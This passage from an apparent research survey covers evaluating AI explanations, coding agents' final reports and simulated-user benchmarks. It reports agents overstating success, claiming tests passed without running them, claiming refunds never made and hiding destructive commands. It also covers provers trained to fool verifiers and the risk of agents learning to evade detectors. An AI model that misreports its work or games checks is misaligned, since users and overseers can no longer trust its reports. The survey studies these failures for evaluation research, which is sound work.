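Roytburg and colleagues conclude that more accurate models tend to be worse at transfer, and report a correlation of −0.39. The overall rankings support this less strongly. GPT-OSS-120B fits the pattern, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 are among the four most accurate models and rank first and third for transfer. The correlation between the two rankings in the table is about −0.17, which could easily be chance with 12 models.

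Length matters more. The four models with the longest traces also rank highest for transfer, partly because the traces are cut at percentages of their length. OpenReasoning-32B's traces average 5,716 tokens and Gemma-3-12B's average 686, so a fifth of the longer trace contains more text than the whole of the shorter one. After Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, the new ranking still correlated at 0.73 with the original, so length isn't the whole explanation.

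Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether traces that were easy to continue were easy to check. A small model judged whether traces were correct, after a larger model had inserted errors into some of them. On mathematics, the checker raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer scores. The correlation between transfer and precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90, or 0.84 after adjusting for length. On the logic questions, precision again rose with transfer, but the share of errors the checker caught did not. On science, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for length. They suggest that the small models lacked the scientific facts they needed, and that clear reasoning could not make up for this.

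Reasoning that other models can easily continue can also spread mistakes. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave several models the same reasoning after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, agreement between the models rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of this agreement was on wrong answers. Transfer utility can't detect this problem because it uses only correct traces.

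### When a weak model can stand in for a person

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran the prediction test on people and AI judges. The readers saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, with or without an explanation, and predicted its answer to a related question.

With explanations written after the answer, accuracy rose by an average of 31.5 percentage points for the weaker AI judge and 15.6 for the stronger one. For the 28 human participants, it rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, though their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. The human and AI results aren't exactly comparable, because people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the AI judges' averages cover three models. Even so, an AI judge made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, and two random guesses would match about half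 the time.

Other comparisons are more encouraging. Mills and colleagues found that GPT-4's results as a predictor were broadly consistent with people's, but because of the disagreements they recommended using it to complement human tests. In the study by Pal and colleagues, people also gave better ratings to explanations that produced more agreement among models. That result is based on 15 researchers' ratings of explanations generated in four ways, not on how well readers performed.

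The weak model can also be too weak or too strong. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, training went similarly with verifiers that had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training was unstable, and one solution contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations" before it calculated an age in dollars. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were accurate but hard to read. Poorly chosen training settings may have contributed to both failures.

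Even a model of the right size may not find the same things difficult as the intended reader. A small model trained on a lot of algebra might easily check the answer with (1 + δ)(1 − δ), while the shop assistant could not. The same model might fail to follow an explanation that a scientist would understand, because it doesn't know the relevant facts. Using a model in place of the reader seems most reasonable when every step can be checked from the text alone and the reader has the skills to do it, as in school mathematics.

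Evaluators can test whether a model is a good substitute for the intended readers by giving the same explanations, including some of wrong answers, to the model and to a sample of those readers. Checking whether the same explanations help both is more useful than checking whether both improve by the same amount. Using several models as readers also helps. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports on two models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour. Testing only weak readers would have made the training look successful, because the explanations helped weak models predict what the trained models would do. They made strong models' predictions worse, because the explanations' specific claims were often wrong.

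### Training on the measure

A developer who can score checkability automatically will probably want to train on the score, and some scores are easy to exploit. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) discusses a test that inserts a word into a question and, if the word changes the model's answer, requires the explanation to mention it. A model could get a perfect score by repeating the entire question in every explanation. The improved version measures whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones, so repeating the question doesn't improve the score.

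Kirchner and colleagues tested what happens when a verifier's approval is the only reward. They removed the two roles and trained the prover to get the highest score it could from the verifier, whether or not its answer was right. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's solutions were correct. Adding the failures to the verifier's examples generally made the verifier harder to fool in this way, but people's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't improve significantly. The result for people comes from the same flawed pilot as the result on sneaky solutions.

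The full game worked better because it used known answers and repeatedly searched for solutions that fooled the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues then trained separate provers solely to attack the finished verifiers. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three kinds of attack for as long as the attacks ran. Smaller verifiers remained vulnerable for several more rounds. These attacks don't cover everything a prover might try. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it can't be applied directly to research proofs like those in First Proof, where readers may need the most help.

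Training on simulatability has produced narrow improvements. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning that let another model predict how an answer would change. Some questions included a hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one option. After training, another model was 35 points better at detecting from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer, on a measure that balances missed cases and false alarms. This improvement didn't extend to hints that argued against an option, and prediction on ordinary related questions improved by only two points.

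Roytburg and colleagues suggest using transfer utility in training too, but they haven't tested it. A model could raise the main score by stating its answer early or by writing more. The score for evenness would penalise an early answer, but it might not stop padding. A developer who tried this would need to test the explanations on people and on weak models that weren't used in training.

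## Do agents' reports tell users what was done?

A coding agent may work for hours, and its user often reads only the message it writes at the end. The maintainers' reviews described earlier judged agents' code, not these messages. If the message says "all tests pass", the user can't tell from that sentence whether the agent ran any tests. The software that runs the agent usually logs every file the agent opens and every command it runs, so evaluators can compare the message with what the agent did.

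An agent's final report can mislead the user by leaving out unfinished work or by claiming that it was done. Suppose an agent fixes two of three bugs. If it writes "I fixed the login bug and the search bug", this is true, but the user may not realise that the third bug remains. If it writes "All three bugs are fixed", the report is false and the user has little reason to check for a remaining bug.

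### How much of the work a report mentions

In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) measured how much coding agents' closing reports leave out. They studied SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. A language model split each closing report into claims. The researchers then matched each claim to at most one logged action, using fixed rules where they could and a model's judgement elsewhere. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions.

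A model also read each report on its own and listed the kinds of action the agent had taken, such as reading, writing or running commands. Each list was scored against the log with F1, which is high only if the list is both accurate and complete. The average was 0.20 out of 1, so the lists matched the logs poorly.

A good summary leaves out most steps, so a report that covers a low share of the agent's actions isn't necessarily bad. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions, for an F1 of at most 0.13. To score much higher, an agent would have to list dozens of steps, including every file it opened while looking for a bug.

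The share of actions that reports omitted was also only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The share of actions mentioned is therefore a poor measure of how good a report is.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also compared reports with the plans that agents had stated beforehand. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Part of this correlation comes from how resemblance was measured. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so no report can match the plan better than it matches the log. The correlation therefore probably exaggerates how much reports drift toward the plan, but the measure doesn't explain why some reports matched an abandoned plan better than they matched the log.

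### Questions about the state of the task

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CTXGAP, a benchmark that measures which facts about the work a reader can recover from the agent's reports, rather than counting actions.

1. An agent works on a real software issue in four stages: it investigates, writes a fix, runs tests and reports the results, then assesses the remaining risk.
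2. After each stage, a language model extracts facts from the full record, such as a failed attempt or a rejected option, and rates their importance. Trivial facts are left out.
3. The model turns a sample of the facts into questions with reference answers.
4. A reader model answers the same questions from the agent's reports so far and, separately, from the full record of its commands, their output and its reasoning. A judge model gives each answer 1, 0.5 or 0.

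The main result is the difference between the two accuracies. Xu and colleagues dropped questions that the reader could answer from the task description alone or could not answer even from the full record. This left 4,799 questions about 37 tasks.

| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Everything shown in the terminal window | 25,477 | 73.6% |
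| The full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The gap between the reports and the full record is 40.7 points. Still, the reports supported about half the answers at 4% of the record's length, which a count of actions would not have shown. When Xu and colleagues asked the agents the same questions directly, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. A user who knew what to ask could therefore have learned most of the missing facts from the agents.

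The gap was similar for successful repairs. At the final stage of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the reader scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the record. At that point, the agents had just been explicitly asked to assess the remaining risk.

Some of the missing facts matter much more than others. In a task on Django, a framework for building websites, the agent worked out that its change could crash some sites. A person who changed their password and then opened the site on another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. The reports did not convey this condition, which anyone about to merge the fix would want to know. In a task on pytest, a testing tool, few people would need the missing fact, which was that an early comparison run had failed partway through before the agent restored its files and repeated the run successfully.

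To see whether the gap came mostly from trivial questions, Xu and colleagues had two models label whether the answers to 200 questions would help someone supervising the work. The gap was 36.1 points on the questions that both models labelled useful. No human checked the labels.

Two people examined 195 facts that the reader had failed to recover from the reports. One attributed 55% of the gap to facts that the agent had mentioned in too little detail and 42% to facts it had not mentioned; the other attributed 59% and 34%. For example, one agent wrote that it had tested its work with a fake version of a database program, but did not say that it had written two scripts or what each did. Adding another brief mention of such facts did not detectably change the reader's accuracy. Adding evidence from the record raised accuracy by 19 points more than a mention did, but the researchers could see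 the reference answer when they chose the evidence, and some of it nearly repeated that answer.

### Fitting more into the same length

An agent could close the gap by pasting its whole log into the report, so a fair test has to limit length. Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite the reports for 129 checkpoints, using the full record and keeping the total length about the same. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 75.5% with an ordinary rewrite, and to 75.7% with one that targeted the kinds of facts agents tend to omit. The difference between the two rewrites could easily be due to chance.

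They also kept the original reports and added a summary to each. When the summaries were about the same length, targeted ones led to 69.7% accuracy and ordinary ones to 67.3%. Without a length limit, targeted summaries led to 68.6% and ordinary ones to 51.8%, but the targeted ones were more than three times as long, so most of that advantage could have come from the extra text.

The rewrites show that agents could convey more in the same space, but not that they would do so while working, since the rewriting model had the full record and no other task.

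A model wrote the questions from the record, so they may also favour details such as exact file names. A separate version of the whole procedure, built on a different model, produced a similar gap of 39.8 points on the same sessions. But the readers in both versions were models, and neither version shows how much a report should convey. A report that answered 93% of these questions would probably be too detailed for most users.

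### Claims that go beyond the work

Falsely claiming that something works is harder to excuse than leaving out details, which an agent may have to do to keep a report short. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew over time, although the overall rate of developers' objections fell.

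Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, began with 1,221 of these annotations from SWE-chat. They kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the records and classified 339 of them.

| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent wrote "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong place |
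| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | It reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | It presented one possible cause of silent audio as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | It cited a health check of the old version as evidence that the new one was running |

Some claims belong to more than one category. The percentages cover only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted. Errors that users rarely notice could be distributed differently across the categories.

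In the largest category, 110 claims overstated how complete the work was, 71 promised behaviour under conditions the code did not handle, and 56 treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. In one of the 56, a user's plugin hung when OpenCode, a coding tool, started. The agent rebuilt the plugin and tested it in isolation with a mock client, a stand-in for the program it normally communicates with. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should now start without hanging. The plugin hung again when the user tried it.

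The agent had done real work, and the test it reported was real. The record supports the claim that the plugin passed with a mock client, but not that it would start in OpenCode, because the test never used OpenCode's actual services. Yang and colleagues suggest a faithful report that gives the test result and says that startup in OpenCode still needs to be checked. Their version is about as long as the agent's, and it tells the user both what the agent achieved and what to try next.

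To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues also annotated 435 reports from a random sample of sessions, whether or not anyone had complained. They found that 162 reports (37.2%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if it went beyond the evidence, even if it might have been true. Most reports make several checkable claims, so the rate per claim is lower. The detection results below imply that about a fifth of the claims were unfaithful.

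After a user challenged a claim, resolving the problem took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### Can a model find the unsupported claims?

Yang and colleagues built a detector on GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and compares each one with the record of the preceding work, using their categories as a guide. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

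| Measure | Detector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |

In one report, the agent described a list as having "infinite scroll", but users had to press a "Load more" button to see more items. The detector flagged this mismatch, which the baseline missed. The detector also raised some false alarms, such as flagging the lack of extra confirmation that a standard installation command had created its usual file. The same research team produced the detector and the human labels, so the two may share some errors.

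Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge agents' claims against the session logs, then checked 99 of those claims by hand. The model had accepted 67% of them, while the human coder accepted only 36%. One claim the coder rejected was "All tests pass", from a session in which the agent had searched through test files but never run them. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

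*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found a similar weakness in customer service conversations from the successor to τ-bench. In 616 of 1,730 failed attempts, the agent ended by claiming to have completed an action, such as a refund, that the database did not show. Advani asked five AI judges to tell these false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best judge would rank the false success as more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing language as evidence of success, even when they had the tool results and a full description of the task.

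Yang and colleagues used a newer model and had it look for evidence for each claim, whereas Advani's judges gave one verdict on the whole task. Either difference could explain their better result, as could the studies' different tasks and measures. Still, a judge with access to the record may use it poorly.

### Simpler checks across products

Some mismatches do not require a model to detect. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, gave 14 combinations of model and coding tool six small scenarios, three times each, and let them run unsupervised. A script compared each final message with the command log and flagged a run if the agent

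- claimed that tests passed without having run any,
- ran a destructive command and never mentioned it, or
- edited files and then said almost nothing.

The script flagged 5 of Gemini CLI's 18 runs and 2 of Claude Code's, while most combinations had no flags. The test costs about two dollars per combination, so an evaluator could repeat it for every release. But with only 18 runs, a combination with no flags could still do something the script flags in about one run in six. The script would also have missed the false assurance about the plugin, because that agent had run a test.

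*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from agents assigned to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted 9 of 61 final reports. All nine were among the 40 in which the agent claimed to have finished; in the other 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the program it delivered differed from every version it had run.

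This rate of 15% is not comparable with the 37% from SWE-chat, because Wang and colleagues counted only contradicted claims, not unsupported ones. They also did not count a failure on hidden test cases against an agent that had accurately described its own testing, so a report on poor work could still count as accurate. On the tasks that required a whole new agent, the work averaged 11 points out of 100 on the hidden cases, but the records contradicted only 6 of the 42 reports.

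### Scoring reports claim by claim

An evaluator can score a report's accuracy against the record, separately from the task outcome and the quality of the writing. The simplest score is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims that can be checked against the record.

Yang and colleagues propose testing such a score by keeping the work fixed and changing only the report. Their suggestion, applied to the plugin, might look like this:

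| Report | Task outcome | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| The plugin passed its test, so it will start normally in OpenCode. | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| The plugin passed a test with a mock client. I have not tried starting it in OpenCode. | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| I made some changes to the plugin. | 0 | 1 of 1 |

The outcome is the same in every row because the plugin still hangs. The overstated report gets a lower accuracy score than the faithful one, but the vague report gets full marks too. An agent rewarded only for avoiding false claims could therefore learn to say very little. Questions like those in CTXGAP would reveal what the vague report omits. Its reader could not say what the test covered or what remained to be checked, but a reader of the faithful report could. The evaluator needs to measure both accuracy and coverage, neither of which depends on how polished the sentences are.

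A simple count gives every claim equal weight, although a wrong number of to-do items usually does less harm than a false statement that a fix is live. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of their 395 candidate claims because the record contained no clear answer. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample, about a third of all claims concerned outcomes, such as a bug being fixed. A list of commands often can't confirm these claims, so the evaluator may have to run the software.

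Developers could also use claim-level scores in training. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect detector might learn to evade it. Nobody has yet tested whether such training would make reports more accurate without reducing how much work agents complete.

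## How is conduct in a conversation graded together with the result?

Users depend on what an agent tells them during its work as well as on its closing report. The agent may need to ask for a missing detail, admit that a request is impossible or get permission before it spends the user's money. Most researchers test this with a simulated user, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. They can then grade the result, the conversation or both.

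### Customer service

The successors to τ-bench, the customer service test described earlier, keep its written policy and simulated customer. They also keep its two checks, one on the final database and one on the information given to the customer. According to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026), an attempt at an airline or retail task in τ²-bench passes only if both checks succeed.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) gives an example of an airline task in which a customer asks to change a reservation, asks about adding travel insurance, then decides to cancel and asks about the refund. The agent should ask for the customer's ID, explain that customers can't add insurance by changing a booking, and ask why the customer is cancelling. It should also say that the refund will go to the original payment method within five to seven business days.

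Suppose a grader like τ-bench's checks that the database shows a cancelled reservation and that the agent's messages mention the refund period.

| What the agent does | Database check | Information check |
|---|---|---|
| Follows all the expected steps | Pass | Pass |
| Never asks why the customer is cancelling | Pass | Pass |
| Wrongly says that the customer could have added insurance | Pass | Pass |
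| Asks for the customer's ID three times | Pass | Pass |
| Buries the refund period in a page of rules | Pass | Pass |
| Cancels but never mentions the refund period | Pass | Fail |
| Says it has cancelled, and when the refund will arrive, but does nothing | Fail | Pass |

The first five conversations get full marks, although one skips a required step and another misinforms the customer. The required information could include the rule on insurance, but the grader would still miss the repeated question and the page of rules.

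The final state can reveal more about the agent's communication when the customer has to do part of the task. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which both the agent and the simulated customer can act, as in technical support. The agent can't carry out the customer's steps itself, so unclear instructions can make the task fail. Agents performed significantly worse when they had to guide a user than when they worked alone.

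Sierra, the company behind these tests, released τ³-bench in March 2026, adding tasks on live voice calls and large collections of company documents. Sierra reports that frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. When the document tasks came out, the best model, GPT-5.2, passed only 25.5% at the first attempt, and the highest score was about 40% even when the agent was given the relevant documents directly. Success on those tasks still depends on the final state of the database, so a low score doesn't show that the agent communicated badly.

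### Flaws in the tasks

Koren and colleagues had AI judges rate the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, which includes fixes that Sierra collected from users of earlier versions. On a scale of 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an average score of 3.50 for how well the expected behaviour matched the customer's request, and GPT-5.4 gave 4.54. For how well the expected behaviour matched the policy, they gave averages of 5.28 and 3.80, respectively.

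Koren and colleagues explain that a task typically states only the final outcome, such as whether the agent should approve a cancellation. The judges take off marks because the task leaves out steps that the policy requires on the way, such as collecting information or asking for confirmation. These scores therefore don't mean that most of the expected outcomes are wrong.

The tasks also test only part of the policy. For 31% to 46% of the rules, depending on the judge, at least three tasks had the customer ask for something the rule forbids. Koren and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the rules is never challenged, but some of the remaining rules may have had one or two such tasks.

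Automatically generated tasks describe the agent's conduct in more detail, but some of the details are wrong. In one task, the customer only wants to cancel a flight, but the expected behaviour has the agent first help change the booking and ask for a refund method, so an agent that followed the policy would not match it. Other generated tasks left out a required confirmation or told the agent to do something the policy forbids. This evidence comes mainly from AI judges. One person rated 50 of the generated tasks, and the judges' scores had a moderate to strong correlation with that person's, with rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.67.

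### Asking the right questions

Evaluators can measure an agent's questions directly if they know what information it lacks.

interaction recall = needed questions that the agent asked ÷ all needed questions

interaction precision = needed questions that the agent asked ÷ all questions it asked

Suppose an agent is booking a dinner and needs five facts that only the user knows: the date, the time, the number of guests, any allergies and whether a deposit is acceptable. It asks six questions, one for each of the first four facts and two for a name and phone number it already has. Its recall is 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and its precision is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%. An agent that asked twenty questions to collect all five facts would have 100% recall and 25% precision. Neither measure covers how clearly the agent words its questions.

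Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, created the missing information on purpose. They took tasks that an agent could solve alone in a simulated set of nine apps, then changed each one in at least one of three ways:

- They removed a detail, so that "the shirt I bought last week" could mean several shirts.
- They made the request impossible, for example by giving an email address that doesn't exist.
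- They added a reason to check before acting, such as a sharp rise in price.

The simulated user holds the missing facts as question-and-answer pairs. If the agent's question matches one, the user answers it. Otherwise the user deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide for itself. An attempt counts as a success only if the final state is right and the agent asked every needed question. Extra questions don't lower the score, because an agent may have good reason to ask something the designers didn't expect.

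The best agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 48.6% of the 516 tasks and on 35.7% of those that combined two or three of the changes. In successful attempts, agents' recall was 100% and their precision was 80% to 91%. In failed attempts, recall was 37% to 40% and precision was 40% to 47%.

This correlation doesn't show that better questions caused the successes. A confusing task could make an agent both ask poor questions and make mistakes in the apps. The designers also made sure that every missing fact matters for the result, which largely explains the high recall among the successes.

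An experiment with GPT-5.5 gives better evidence that the information matters. The agent succeeded on 41.8% of tasks under normal conditions, 78.1% when it received all the missing facts at the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything. The last two figures count only the final state, which is a slightly easier standard. Chen and colleagues also found agents that never noticed that information was missing, invented an answer, asked a question too vague to help, or forgot the original request after getting a good reply.

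### Asking more often

In *iPrefBench*, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) changed how much agents asked. Their 130 tasks run on a simulated iPhone, and the agent can read a history of 3,051 things the user has done. For example, the agent should look up the user's usual restaurant in the history, but it has to ask about tonight's party size. Ning and colleagues base their measures on Grice's maxim of quantity. A question counts against precision if the agent has asked it before or if the answer is already in the history.

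By default, the seven agents asked too little. They asked for between 10.6% and 44.2% of the information they needed from the user (recall), and their precision ranged from 60.4% to 77.1%. Kimi K3 asked for only 15.9%, yet it was right on 39.3% of the choices that depended on such information. It must have guessed some of them, and grading only the result would reward those guesses.

Ning and colleagues then told two models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting.

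| Model | Told to ask first | Recall | Precision | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No | 21.2% | 70.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Yes | 69.0% | 60.9% | 35.4% |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation in AppWorld-UL, because the researchers changed how much the agents asked and kept the tasks the same. The improvement also came where answers should help. Sonnet 5 got 82.0% of the choices that required a question right, up from 41.5%, while its score on choices it could work out from the history barely changed. But it also interrupted more, going from about one round of questions in every four tasks to 1.37 per task, and more than half of what it asked for was unnecessary. Ning and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn when to ask, since telling them to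 ask more also leads to unnecessary questions.

### How much the user has to correct

Users also spend effort telling an agent that it has gone wrong. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, measured this by replaying real coding sessions with new agents. From 11,260 recorded sessions, they kept 109 for which they could restore the original code and check the outcome. The new agent receives the original user's first request. After each of its turns, a simulated user either stays silent or sends a message that reflects what the original user wanted. An AI judge scores the final code against a fixed list of goals, and a separate formula measures the effort:

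user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

A correction states that the work is wrong or incomplete, while a nudge only implies doubt. Two corrections and three nudges would give a score of 2.6.

Across the seven models, those with higher pass rates tended to need less user correction (correlation −0.92). Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its attempts and needed the least correction, 1.38 on average, while MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed the most, 2.17. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that stronger agents need less steering.

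A correlation that strong also means the correction score adds little to the ranking. Users have to correct bad code however well the agent communicates, so the score reflects both poor work and poor communication. Comparing models with similar pass rates would help separate the two effects, but here those models also needed similar amounts of correction. For example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both passed 58% of attempts and had a correction score of 1.59.

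The score for the code doesn't measure only correctness either. When Wu and colleagues graded the patches from the original sessions, only 78% passed. About 35% of the goals those patches missed were about the process, such as explaining the change to the user, which a patch can't do.

### Understanding the request and delivering the software

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two scores more cleanly. It contains 100 tasks built from real jobs on Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent starts with an incomplete request and questions a simulated client until it decides it knows enough. Li and colleagues then copy the conversation into two runs. In one, the agent writes the software, which must pass every acceptance test. In the other, it answers questions about what the client wants, and an AI judge gives each answer 1,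 0.5 or 0. The runs have to be separate because a question such as "Which cancellations qualify for a refund?" could remind the agent of a rule it had overlooked.

GPT-6 Astra came first on both measures, passing 67.0% of tasks and scoring 87.5% on the questions. The two scores correlated at 0.89 across nine models. For two of the models, Li and colleagues also varied how much the agent could find out.

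| What the agent knew | Tasks passed by GPT-5.6 Luna | Tasks passed by GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Only the incomplete request and project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus a conversation with the client | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The conversation recovered between half and two thirds of the performance lost because of the incomplete request. Even with complete requirements, the models failed at least a quarter of the tasks, so some of the difficulty lies in the programming.

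The scores agreed less well on individual requirements. Depending on the model, between 6.1% and 7.8% of the 512 requirements had a correct answer but failing code. In other cases the code worked even though the answer was wrong. Agents also misunderstood some of what the client told them, giving wrong answers for 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Interaction recall would have counted those cases as successes.

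The question score measures only what the agent understood, so an agent could get full marks after an interview that was tiresome for the client. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client and the judge as well as taking part as an agent. This could have favoured it, although its question score of 71.8% was the lowest of the nine.

### Explaining each step to a user who can't see the screen

For some users, the explanation is the main way to follow what an agent is doing. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents NeXUI, a test of agents that operate web pages for blind and visually impaired people. A page may change after a click without the user's screen reader announcing it, so the agent has to explain each action as it takes it. In 43 of the 225 tasks, the agent must also stop before an important step. For example, it may fill in a payment but must return control to the user before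 pressing the final button.

NeXUI scores success, safety, efficiency and explanations separately. An explanation scores well if it matches the action, refers to what is on the page, connects the step to the user's goal and stays short. In some cases the scorer can also check the agent's prediction against the next state of the page, which tests accuracy as well as style.

| Model | Tasks completed | Explanation score (out of 1) |
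|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 4% | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44% | 0.74 |

These results cover only 25 tasks, and the top two models differ by just one task. All three models are fast and low-cost, and the strongest current models might do much better. Each task permits only one sequence of actions, so an agent that finds another valid route fails. Patapati reports no trial with blind or visually impaired users, so it is unclear whether such a user could follow the work or catch a mistake when an agent scores 0.74.

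### When the user wants to learn

In a tutoring session, giving the right answer immediately can be a mistake. A tutor might ask the shop assistant from the earlier example what the second 20% is 20% of, instead of telling her that the price ends 4% lower. An answer matcher would score that reply zero because it contains no answer. A test of tutoring therefore has to score the model's teaching separately from its ability to solve the problem. The most direct measure of the teaching would be whether the student can solve a new problem alone afterwards.

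*PersonaCodeBench* (Wang, Hou et al., 2026) is a coding test whose simulated users include students. It adds 186 requirements that depend on the user to 100 existing tasks. A student may want an explanation of the error and a way to check their own understanding, while a shop owner may be unable to install software. One grader checks the code and another checks the user's requirements. GPT-6 Astra did best, satisfying both graders on 48% of tasks.

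GPT-6 Luna met the requirements for both the result and its conduct on 2 of the 20 tasks with a student. Its work met the student's own requirements in 6 of the 13 sessions that received a valid grade. In one session, the agent gave the explanation, comparison and self-check that the student had asked for, but its code did not meet the requirements. In another, with a user making a first contribution to a project, the code passed its tests and the judge accepted the explanation of the fix, but the agent did not mention in its handover that earlier checks had failed.

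Over the 100 tasks, Luna's code passed 24% of the time, compared with 45% when Wang and colleagues removed the added requirements. This suggests that looking after the user can get in the way of the programming, but the drop may be larger than usual for Luna because the researchers used it to select the tasks, looking for ones it could solve only without the added requirements.

None of this measures learning. When a simulated student asks for an explanation and an AI judge accepts it, that doesn't establish that a person learned anything, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge about one such session.

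### Are simulated users like real ones?

Simulated users are easier to work with than people. In AppWorld-UL, the simulated user has an exact answer to every question the agent needs to ask. In SWE-Clar, a second model checks the simulated client's replies for mistakes and omissions before the agent sees them. Real people often don't know which details matter, and participants in the medical chatbot trial left out symptoms that would have changed the advice. A person might also lose patience after several needless questions, whereas the AppWorld-UL user deflects them.

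Simulated users can also be harder to satisfy. In one PersonaCodeBench session, the simulated user kept asking for evidence of a change because its view of the files was empty. The agent had already made and tested the change but spent three more turns repeating its checks.

Researchers often check whether a simulated user follows its instructions. Chen and colleagues judged only 4 of 312 replies in AppWorld-UL to be wrong, and Ning and colleagues found that 96.6% of the replies in iPrefBench answered exactly what the agent had asked. These checks rule out one source of error, but a reply can follow the instructions and still be unlike anything a person would write.

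An agent's score depends somewhat on which model plays the simulated user. On AppWorld-UL, the same GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2%, 41.8% or 44.5% with three different user models. Chen and colleagues call this stable, but the 5.3-point range is not much smaller than the 6.8-point gap between GPT-5.5 and the best agent.

Wu and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of coding sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and asked which was real. The annotators picked the simulated one in 46% of 312 judgements, which is close to chance, so the messages looked realistic. Their timing and purpose may still have been wrong. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) ran the same simulated user design on 89 sessions and had a model label the simulated user's errors. In 96.1% of the replays, the simulated user at least once let the agent carry on where the real user had stepped in.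 A user this passive would make an agent's user correction score look better than it should.

Kim and colleagues built a rival simulator that keeps track of what the user wanted and why they objected to something. To test it, they replayed each session with one agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and another that avoided them. If the simulated user is realistic, the second agent's session should go better. It went better in 66.3% of comparisons using their simulator and 55.6% using the SWE-Together design, and the latter result could easily be chance. However, in 52.2% of replays, their simulator asked for work that the real user had never requested.

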